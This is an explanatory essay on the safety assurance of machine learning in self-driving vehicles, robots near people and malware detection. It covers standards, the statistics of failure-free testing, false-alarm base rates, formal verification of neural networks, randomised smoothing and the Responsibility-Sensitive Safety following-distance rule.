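# Assuring machine learning in self-driving vehicles, robots and cyber defence

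## Three uses of machine learning and what it means to assure them

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers collect data, such as street photographs labelled with the outline of every pedestrian, and run a training procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs agree with the labels. The trained model is then used on inputs that were not in the data. Carmakers use such models to find people and vehicles in camera images. Robot makers use them so that a robot can learn a movement from a person's demonstration, and security companies use them to distinguish hostile software and network traffic from ordinary software and traffic.

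*Safety assurance* means giving justified confidence, before and during use, that a system's risk of harm is acceptably low. Engineers have long done this for brakes, aircraft controls and railway signals, using methods that depend on knowing exactly what each part should do. Nobody has that knowledge in full for a learned model, so developers and researchers offer other evidence: calculations from test mileage, mathematical proofs, benchmark scores, staged attacks, operating records and accident reports. The value of each depends a good deal on the use, because cars, household robots and virus scanners fail in different ways.

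### Why ordinary safety engineering does not carry over

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, shows how the older method works. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) goes through its software part requirement by requirement. The standard defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". Engineers first list hazards, meaning events or states that can cause a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. They set a safety goal for each hazard and refine the goals, level by level, into requirements for hardware and software, checking the design at each level against the one above. How strict they must be depends on a risk grade from A (lowest) to D (highest), and the standard lists 83 software methods. The procedure centres on rigour in development rather than a measured error rate,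 on the premise that enough rigour brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

That premise needs a requirement to check against. An engineer can write one for a brake controller, such as reaching full pressure within a set number of milliseconds of the signal. Nobody can write the equivalent for "pedestrian", a category that includes people in wheelchairs, people behind umbrellas and children in carnival costume. Salay and Czarnecki argue that rules capture such human categories only in part, and that examples have to supply the rest. "Malware" is hard to define for a different reason, because it depends on purpose. An Android app that reads text messages and copies them to a remote server may be a backup tool or spyware, and the code can look much the same in both cases.

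Training data are an inadequate specification because they cover only their own examples, while a real specification covers every possible input, including the ones nobody thought of. Dangerous situations are rare, so the data may contain very few of them. Checking the model against its training data also proves little, because the training procedure made the two agree. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) starts from the fact that the training data specify the component, and concludes that engineers should write requirements for the data. It lists the tools for doing so among the research gaps.

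Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 still apply to machine learning, giving a method that the standard highly recommends twice the weight of one that it merely recommends. When the specification is missing, about half of the methods still apply (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). When the specification is complete but people cannot read the model's inner workings, as is usual with neural networks, nearly all the testing methods still apply (0.97), but only about a quarter of the verification methods do (0.26), since a reviewer cannot walk through millions of numerical weights the way he walks through code. A network that looks for pedestrians has both problems. These scores rest on the two researchers' own judgment, so the second decimal means little, but it is hard to dispute that many methods no longer apply. *Practical Solutions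 for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) cites an earlier count by the same group, in which about 40 percent of the software safety methods did not apply to learned models. IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends, explicitly recommends against artificial intelligence algorithms, as *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) points out.

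Training also creates problems. A learned model has an error rate even on its test data, so engineers must assume that it will sometimes fail, and the measured rate is an estimate that may not match the rate in a particular vehicle. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, add that training is unstable because the same data can produce a different model on a second run, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. They suggest partial specifications as a remedy. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a simple check can reject some false detections, but such a check can't find pedestrians the model has missed.

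All this analysis is several years old, and newer standards such as UL 4600 deal with autonomous systems directly, but the gap remains. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on an April 2024 seminar of safety engineers and machine-learning researchers. The participants noted that engineers have fault models for conventional hardware and software. These are tested theories of how things break, which engineers use to decide what to control and what to test. The participants found no such theory for learned models and concluded that, for now, this limits the models to functions whose failure people can accept. They also discussed a milder view, that safety belongs to the whole system, so one learned component need not overturn established safety engineering if conventional components guard against its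 failures. They thought this approach promising in places like factories but doubted that it would transfer easily to open roads. They also recognised that conventional safeguards sacrifice much of what makes a learned model useful, namely its ability to handle cases nobody programmed.

### Safety, security and some terms

*Safety* concerns harm that nobody intended, and *security* concerns harm that an opponent brings about. Snow on a stop sign is a safety problem, while a sticker designed to make a camera system misread the sign is a security problem. Evidence about how the system handles snow may be worthless for judging how it handles the sticker. Suppose a model errs on one image in a million. If images arrive by chance, an engineer can multiply that rate by the number of images to get the expected number of errors. But an opponent who finds an image the model gets wrong can present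 it every time. ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), the research agenda of a European network, starts from the observation that most machine learning is designed for good average behaviour, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Security therefore requires a *threat model*, a formal statement of what the attacker and the defender can do.

The two aims can also conflict. Security requires frequent updates, but safety engineers want a system to stay as it was when they assessed it. Participants at the Dagstuhl meeting organised by Troubitsyna and colleagues found that current standards offer no clear method for including security risks in a safety assessment.

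Several terms describe how a model relates to its surroundings. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a shuttle bus, this might be one mapped campus, at speeds below 25 km/h and never in snow. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data in use, as when a car trained in Munich drives in Naples. Shift that builds up over time is called *drift*, as when app developers change their habits from year to year. An *out-of-distribution input* is of a kind absent from the training data. ELSA's example is a car that learned street signs in sun and rain and then meets snow. The problem is general. The National Academies observe that the classical theory of machine learning assumes a single unchanging distribution and breaks down when that distribution changes.

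The *detection rate* is the share of harmful items that a detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 apps are malicious. A detector that catches 95 of them and also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless apps has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. Even with these rates, more than half of its alarms are false. *Calibration* is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model assigns 90 percent confidence to each of a hundred pedestrian detections and only seventy are correct, it is badly calibrated.

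An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model misjudge it, like the sign with the sticker. Researchers test for this weakness in two ways. In a *feature-space attack*, they change the numbers the model reads. For instance, they might flip a zero to a one in the list of functions an app calls, whether or not any real app could produce that list. In a *problem-space attack*, they change the real object, which must still work afterwards. An altered password-stealing app, for example, must still install, run and steal passwords.

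A *benchmark* is a fixed task, data set or simulated environment with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Most benchmarks use recorded data, but in a *closed-loop test* the system's actions change its later inputs. For example, a simulated car that detects a cyclist late also brakes late, and then has to handle the resulting scene. A *runtime safeguard* is a simpler, separately checked component that limits or overrides the learned one during operation, such as a speed limiter on a robot arm. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

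### The three uses side by side

| | Self-driving vehicles | Robots near people | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be hurt | Passengers and other road users | The user, co-workers, visitors | Owners of data and devices; people's bodies only where the attacked computers run machinery or medical care |
| Time for a decision | Fractions of a second | Fractions of a second near a person, longer when planning a task | Moments when blocking a running program, hours when screening new apps |
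| Opponent | Possible | Possible, for example through poisoned training data | Always |
| Cost of a missed detection | A collision | A blow, a trapped hand, a dropped load | Theft, extortion, an outage |
| Cost of a false alarm | Needless braking, with a risk of being hit from behind | An interrupted task, and a user who may disable the protection | Blocked legitimate software, wasted work for analysts |
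| Safe stop | Sometimes; a halt on a motorway is itself a hazard | Usually, unless the robot holds a load or supports a person | None: without the detector the device is exposed |
| Updates | Software releases and security fixes | Possibly continuous, if the robot learns from its user | Constant retraining |

The entries on speed and stopping are rough because self-driving vehicles include both delivery robots on pavements and lorries travelling at 90 km/h.

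The hardest thing to assure in self-driving vehicles is their behaviour in unforeseen situations. Fernández Llorca (2024) describes an environment with almost infinite possibilities, and ELSA notes that no amount of testing can cover every traffic situation. Stopping the vehicle does not always solve the problem.

Robots are difficult to assure because people share their workspace and are also part of their training. A robot must anticipate how a person will move, and the person moves differently because the robot is there. If the robot also keeps learning at home, it no longer behaves quite as it did when an assessor approved it. In *Train your robot in AR*, the Honda researchers Belardinelli, Wang and colleagues intend this continued learning for robots that non-experts can teach.

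In cyber defence, evidence of a detector's performance becomes outdated because malware authors adapt to whatever detectors catch. Last year's detection rate was measured against malware that attackers have since changed.

### ELSA and its use cases

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, was an EU-funded network of universities, research institutes and companies, coordinated by Mario Fritz at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. It began with 26 partners and was planned to run for three years (Jahke, 2022, *ELSA network celebrates official launch in Barcelona*). Its final dates were September 2022 to August 2026, according to Angelov's slide presentation *ELSA*.

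The network divided its research into three "grand challenges". The first, technical robustness and safety, was to develop models that withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs, if possible with a mathematical guarantee. The second, robust private collaborative learning, was to let several parties train a model together without sharing their data, even if some of them try to sabotage it. The third, human agency and oversight, covered models that people can understand and control, and the law and institutions needed for that.

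Across these challenges ran six *use cases*, concrete applications that serve to find out whether general methods work in practice: health, autonomous driving, robotics, multimedia, cybersecurity and document intelligence. An academic and an industrial partner led each one together. ELSA lists the three that matter here as follows:

- Autonomous driving, on robust perception under unexpected conditions: the Max Planck Society (MPG) and the car-parts supplier Valeo.
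- Robotics, on learning through human interaction: KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, and PAL Robotics of Barcelona, which PAL Robotics says contributed its TIAGo robot.
- Cybersecurity, on malware detectors that keep up with new threats: CINI, an Italian inter-university consortium for computer science, and the security company Pluribus One.

Driving and malware detection came under the robustness challenge, but the agenda places robotics under private learning and human oversight. Jahke's account of the launch describes the robotics problem only as one of using data without violating anyone's privacy. The agenda does call for robots to keep their distance from people and move slowly near them. It also notes that protecting privacy can conflict with safety, because the usual method adds noise during training, which can make a robot's movements less accurate and therefore less safe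 near people. Still, ELSA is likely to provide less evidence on physical contact than on street scenes or Android apps.

The benchmarks were meant to give all these groups a common way to compare results. Testing a system against a threat model or a list of risks requires data, rules and a score. In the agenda's malware example, the attacker may insert up to a fixed number of function calls into a malicious app, provided that the app still works, and the score is how far detection falls. A separate test uses apps from later periods to measure how detection declines over time. Running both tests on the same detectors lets researchers investigate whether hardening a detector against artificial attacks also helps against the changes that real malware undergoes. For driving, the designers wanted to compare models trained on identical data, and to replace separate small tests, each for one kind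 of disturbance, with a common one covering glare, dirt on the lens, unfamiliar cities and unknown objects. According to CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, the official project report, the platform opened in June 2023 and had published data sets and metrics for all six use cases by February 2024.

A shared score is better than every laboratory marking its own work, but it measures only a component. The Dagstuhl participants called a "safety metric" for machine learning a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole vehicle in its traffic. The National Academies would want a safety benchmark to divide the task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. The metrics in ELSA's agenda for driving (accuracy, calibration and recognition of unfamiliar inputs) don't weight errors by severity, so missing a traffic cone may lower a model's score as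 much as missing a child.

In *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models*, a paper for a European AI Office workshop on general-purpose AI, Fritz (2025) warned against treating a secret test set as the "root password to AI safety", since developers may fit their models to the test, deliberately or not. He wanted tests that change and adapt, and preferred proofs where possible because later attacks cannot overturn them. The agenda adds, however, that a proof holds only for the attacker it assumes.

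## How much failure-free testing would be enough

The most direct evidence of safety is a long period of operation without failure. The required length can be calculated without knowing how the system works inside. This makes the approach attractive for learned models, which nobody can specify in full.

Suppose a system has a fixed probability r of failing in each unit of operation, say each mile or each hour, and suppose that one unit has no influence on the next. It then gets through a single unit with probability 1 − r and through n units with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). The tester wants a run so long that a system with failure rate r, or a worse one, would probably have failed during it. For a confidence level C, she chooses n so that such a system has at most a 1 − C chance of a clean run:

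n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To claim with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once per thousand hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 hours in all.

The 95 percent means that a system no better than the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the system is safe. Even a system ten times better than the limit has only a 74 percent chance of passing.

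### Driving miles and robot hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applied this formula to cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. By the time of the report, Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. At 50 percent confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, the requirement drops to about 64 million miles, but cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have an even chance of passing.

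It costs far more to show that the cars are better than human drivers. If h is the human death rate per mile and λ the cars' true rate, the number of miles is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, small improvements take a very large number of miles to prove. Proving a 20 percent improvement takes 11 billion miles, while a 5 percent improvement takes 215 billion, or nearly 10,000 years for the same hundred cars.

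| Miles needed, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no such event during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure such a rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

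Kalra and Paddock regard even these figures as optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. Human driving also gets safer over time, partly because of better vehicles. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a self-driving car that is as safe as human drivers in one decade may be less safe than human drivers in the next.

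The formula also applies to robots. Suppose a factory arm must stop whenever a person comes within reach, and this safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Showing this takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot would need 342 years to accumulate those hours, but a maker with a fleet of a thousand could do it in four months.

Many of those hours may be worthless as evidence, because a fault in the stop function stays hidden while nobody approaches the arm. Counting approaches is better than counting hours. Supporting a claim of less than one failed stop in 10,000 approaches takes about 30,000 approaches, with somebody checking that the arm stopped each time. For relays and other conventional parts, engineers can avoid much of this testing by calculating from known failure rates, but they have no such rates for a neural network that detects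 people in camera images.

### Software updates and prior confidence

All of this assumes that the system's failure rate stays the same. A software update may change the rate, for better or worse, so miles driven before the update no longer establish the current rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that test results can support a reliability claim only for the version that produced them, and that every version needs some road testing. Applied strictly, this is impractical for a company with monthly releases, which would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night at RAND's average speed to collect 275 million miles before the next release. Moving to another city raises the same problem because the mix of driving situations changes.

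One reply is that no developer starts from total ignorance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines road mileage with the confidence a developer can justify before testing. Ordinary Bayesian statistics expresses that confidence as a *prior*, which states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test. With few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can defend a full one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a limited statement, such as "we are 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers". It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit the statement.

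For that statement, the least favourable prior gives a 90 percent chance that the car exactly meets its target and a 10 percent chance that it is marginally worse than a human driver. The starting odds in the car's favour are therefore 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. A clean record hardly changes the weight of the first possibility, because a car that met its target would almost always have one. The test therefore has to cut the weight of the second to about 47 percent of its starting value, and e^(−rn) falls to 0.47 after about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With only 10 percent confidence at the start, the odds are 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

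The method therefore shifts much of the burden of proof from road testing to the 90 percent prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting that confidence with simulation, the history of similar systems, and simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. Still, 90 percent is a lot of confidence to have in a car before its first test on a public road. The method is also much stricter than classical statistics once people have died. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles to support a claim that classical statistics would allow after 5 billion. In a December 2025 mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, someone who co-wrote a follow-up to the RAND study complained that people still claim great levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

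The same approach can carry some evidence across an update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the developer is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs another 19 million if the developer is 99 percent confident, and 170 million if the developer is 80 percent confident. The last figure exceeds the old version's total because the developer had strong prior confidence in the old version's design, but has only the belief that the new one is no worse.

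*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a milder change, in which the same car with the same software goes from winter to summer driving in one city. Assuming 90 percent confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, a thousand winter scenarios without failure provided as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less.

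These calculations also depend on the quality of the logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's driving software. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious use of such data can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Better logging helps only partly, because when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, somebody still has to work out what would have happened without the braking.

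### Near misses and harder tests

Counting events more frequent than deaths can also reduce the miles needed. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, and near misses are more common still. Such *surrogate measures* are informative if their ratio to deaths is stable. Decades of records give some idea of that ratio for human drivers, but software has different weaknesses, so its ratio may differ. A car might hardly ever scrape a bumper yet sometimes fail to detect a stationary lorry at motorway speed, in which case its crash count would understate the risk of deaths.

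*Disengagements*, when a human takes over from the software, are a worse surrogate. Test drivers take over when they feel uneasy, so the count depends on how cautious they are and what their employer has told them to do, as well as on the car. Zhao and colleagues find statistical forecasts of disengagements useful for planning a test programme, but argue against basing safety decisions on them.

*Accelerated testing* makes dangerous situations happen more often than they do on the road. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 1,000 miles, and the developer wants to show that such cut-ins cause less than one crash per 100 million miles. On the road this would take about 300 million crash-free miles. The target allows less than one crash per 100,000 cut-ins, so a simulator could show the same thing with about 300,000 crash-free cut-ins. This works only if the developer knows how often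 cut-ins occur and the simulator behaves like the road. The estimate also covers only cut-ins, so it leaves out deaths in situations that nobody thought to simulate.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that scenario testing still lacks a sound rule for when to stop. A developer may have covered every scenario on a list without knowing how much risk remains. Finding many faults also doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. They cite an old study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults would each have caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. Fixing hundreds of those could prevent fewer failures than fixing one fault that ordinary driving reveals every few years. In their models, neither scenario testing nor simply driving more miles is always better.

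Another option is staged deployment. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal in which a few cars drive first and their clean record justifies the next, larger stage, so few people are exposed while confidence is low. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommended pilot studies, along with regulation that changes as evidence comes in, and expected some uncertainty to remain at release whatever the method. I think staged deployment is the most honest of these replies because it makes explicit that part of the test takes place on the public.

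### When the opponent chooses the inputs

The calculation still doesn't work for cyber defence, because an opponent chooses the inputs and so there is no stable failure rate to estimate. If a detector has caught 3 million malicious files in a row, the formula puts its miss rate below one in a million. But once a malware author finds a disguise that works, the detector may miss every file they send.

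In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) notes that vendors can't keep a commercial product's detection patterns secret, so capable intruders will vary their methods to avoid them. In a large evaluation for DARPA, the American military research agency, detection rates were much lower for attacks that were new to the detectors.

His main argument concerns false alarms, and it applies even if attackers stand still. What an analyst needs to know is how likely an alarm is to be right. If p is the share of items that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

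share of alarms that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If one item in ten is malicious, a detector with a detection rate of 78 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, figures from a malware-detection competition, is right in about 90 percent of its alarms. Among 10,000 items, it flags 780 of the 1,000 malicious ones and 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones. If only one item in a thousand is malicious, about 7 percent of the same detector's alarms are right, because among 100,000 items it flags 78 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. A test set with a high proportion of malware can therefore greatly overstate how often the detector's alarms will be right in everyday use.

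Improving the detection rate would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. If this detector caught every malicious item, that share would rise from 7 to 9 percent. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 44 percent.

Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 logged events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At one in 1,000, there would be about a hundred false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He drew on studies of operators in power stations and factories to argue that people stop trusting a device long before its alarms are wrong that often. He acknowledged that the event counts were his own assumptions, and the detectors he reviewed are long obsolete. But the formula applies to any detector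 that searches for something rare.

### Ninety-seven percent and one in a billion

The National Academies give 97.0 percent as the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, and one error in a billion as a common baseline for a safety-critical system that contains an algorithm. Three errors in a hundred is 30 million times the baseline rate. The 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper, but a newer model with 99.9 percent accuracy would still make errors at a million times the baseline rate. Testing can't show that a system meets the baseline, since that would take about 3 billion trials without an error.

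The comparison is a little unfair, partly because not every function has to meet so strict a target. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need only the lowest of the four *safety integrity levels*, the grades engineers use to set such targets, while electronic flight controls would need the highest. An error on one photograph also need not mean that a car fails, because the car films a pedestrian many times as it approaches and may safely miss her in one frame, although it may miss her in every frame if she is carrying something odd.

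The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap alone, and that engineers must design the whole system to tolerate the errors of its parts. They could add radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), or a component that reports when it is unsure. Six detectors that each miss three people in a hundred would together miss fewer than one in a billion if their misses were independent. The misses are not independent, because heavy fog can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time, and two networks trained on the same photographs will tend to overlook the same people.

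## What mathematical proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including situations that have never occurred and inputs that an opponent has chosen, whereas a test covers only the cases in it. But whoever writes the proof must state the assumptions and the desired property exactly, which is hard for a learned model. Some researchers therefore prove limited facts about the model, for instance that no small change to a photograph alters the model's answer. Others put a runtime safeguard around the model, such as a minimum following distance, and prove that the safeguard prevents a certain kind of harm whatever the model does.

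### Exact verification of neural networks

An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used 45 small neural networks. Each takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and gives one of five advisories, which either report "clear of conflict" or order a turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks, including that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

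The verifier searches for a counterexample, a permitted input that violates the desired property (for example, the intruder is close, and the advisory is still clear of conflict). If none exists, the property holds. The search is difficult because each node in the network computes a weighted sum, then passes it on if it is positive or replaces it with zero if it is negative. If an engineer knew which happens at every node, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by starting with a solution that breaks some of the node rules, repairing it step by step, and splitting the problem into two cases only when a repair fails. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

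Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 13 programs were tested on 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Some ACAS Xu questions originally took days, and the contest now allows about two minutes for each. The best programs calculate a lower and an upper bound for every node, layer by layer, and split the problem where the bounds are too loose to decide it. The 2026 contest had 11 teams and 30 benchmarks, up from the 8 teams and 25 benchmarks reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

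How large a network can be verified depends heavily on the question. The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but some of the questions about it involved changes to only a single pixel. Image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters are a safer guide to the size that can be verified. The contest had 400 questions about them, and α,β-CROWN must have settled at least 191 of these, since it failed on only 209 questions across the whole contest. The networks closest to a car's perception system are much simplified. The object detector works on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, in which a pedestrian 40 metres away would be about two pixels tall if the camera had a 60-degree view. The two transformers, small versions of a common type of network, have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of their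 test images correctly.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The contest includes networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. One of them classifies 83.5 percent of the test images correctly. For 66.0 percent, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct when every colour value shifts by up to 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A network trained for shifts of up to 8 steps classifies 57.2 percent correctly, and the proofs cover 35.5 percent. For a wider network, 14 percent of the questions remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

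These proofs also cover only specific kinds of change. One traffic-sign network in the contest reads 96.5 percent of German signs correctly, but only 88.2 percent of Belgian signs and 81.5 percent of Chinese ones. Its benchmark tests whether the answer for a German sign survives shifts of up to 15 brightness steps, so even a perfect result would not cover the Belgian signs. Another benchmark, intended for indoor robots, covers camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far smaller than the shaking whenever a robot crosses a doorsill.

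A verifier is software and can be wrong. The organisers recorded wrong answers, or missing or invalid counterexamples, for 8 of the 13 programs, including one for the winner. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with no such errors recorded. The lack of recorded errors is less reassuring than it seems, because on most questions the organisers discover a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the running network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the limit may depend on the computer. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for verifiers.

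### Randomised smoothing

For large networks, there is a guarantee that requires less computation and treats the network as a black box. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add different random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each copy and take the most frequent answer. A small malicious change has little effect on this answer because the random noise is much larger than the change.

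The strength of the guarantee depends on how clearly the winning answer wins. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than the *certified radius* R can alter the final answer, where

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.66, or about 1.16. If the network gives the same answer on only 90 percent of the copies and the runner-up on the other 10 percent, the radius falls to 0.64.

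The radius measures the size of the whole change to an image: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one value from black to full brightness, or a thousand values by 8 of 255 brightness steps each. A sticker that changes a thousand values by 100 steps has size 12. Light fog that brightens all 150,528 values of a typical test image by 20 steps has size 30. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49 percent of images at radius 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. The fog is ten times the largest radius they list, though a human driver would barely notice it. The classifier that did best at radius 0.5 was right on only 67 percent of unaltered images.

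Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee rests on sampling and holds with a chosen level of confidence. By the formula for failure-free testing, the network must judge about 690 noisy copies of a single image without an error to show with 99.9 percent confidence that it misjudges fewer than one in a hundred. A car that has a fraction of a second to decide can hardly process that many copies of every frame.

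Cohen and colleagues proved that these probabilities support no larger radius, so later researchers can enlarge it only by making the network steadier under noise. Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, note that strong noise spoils a detailed image before the radius becomes large, so they partition the pixels to keep it recognisable. They report considerable gains in certified accuracy, but the guarantee still covers only small changes to pixels. Two of the verifiers in the 2026 contest also use sampling to give probabilistic guarantees for networks too large for exact methods.

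### A safe following distance

A proof about behaviour can start from the physics of braking and doesn't need the network's weights. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which sells driving technology. The rules are mathematical versions of common-sense principles such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

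The simplest rule sets the gap between two cars in one lane. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The rear car needs a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. Then it brakes, perhaps more gently than the front car. The gap must be at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time is a, the minimum braking it then applies is b, and the front car's maximum braking is B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

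Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 40.4 metres.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front car considers one dangerous moment at a time. While the gap exceeds d, the rear car may drive freely. Once the gap falls to d, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes, and by the definition of d it either regains a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment. With several cars nearby, the software can calculate a limit for each and obey the strictest. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as a way of breaking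 the goal of safety down into concrete conditions that engineers can check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal theorems for cars that follow each other and for cars that approach head-on in the same lane. Cars approaching head-on must both brake, and with the numbers above and 4 m/s² of braking for each, they need about 131 metres.

The rule applies no matter how the car chooses its actions, so it can serve as a runtime safeguard. A learned planner proposes a manoeuvre, and a much simpler program checks the gap and brakes if necessary.

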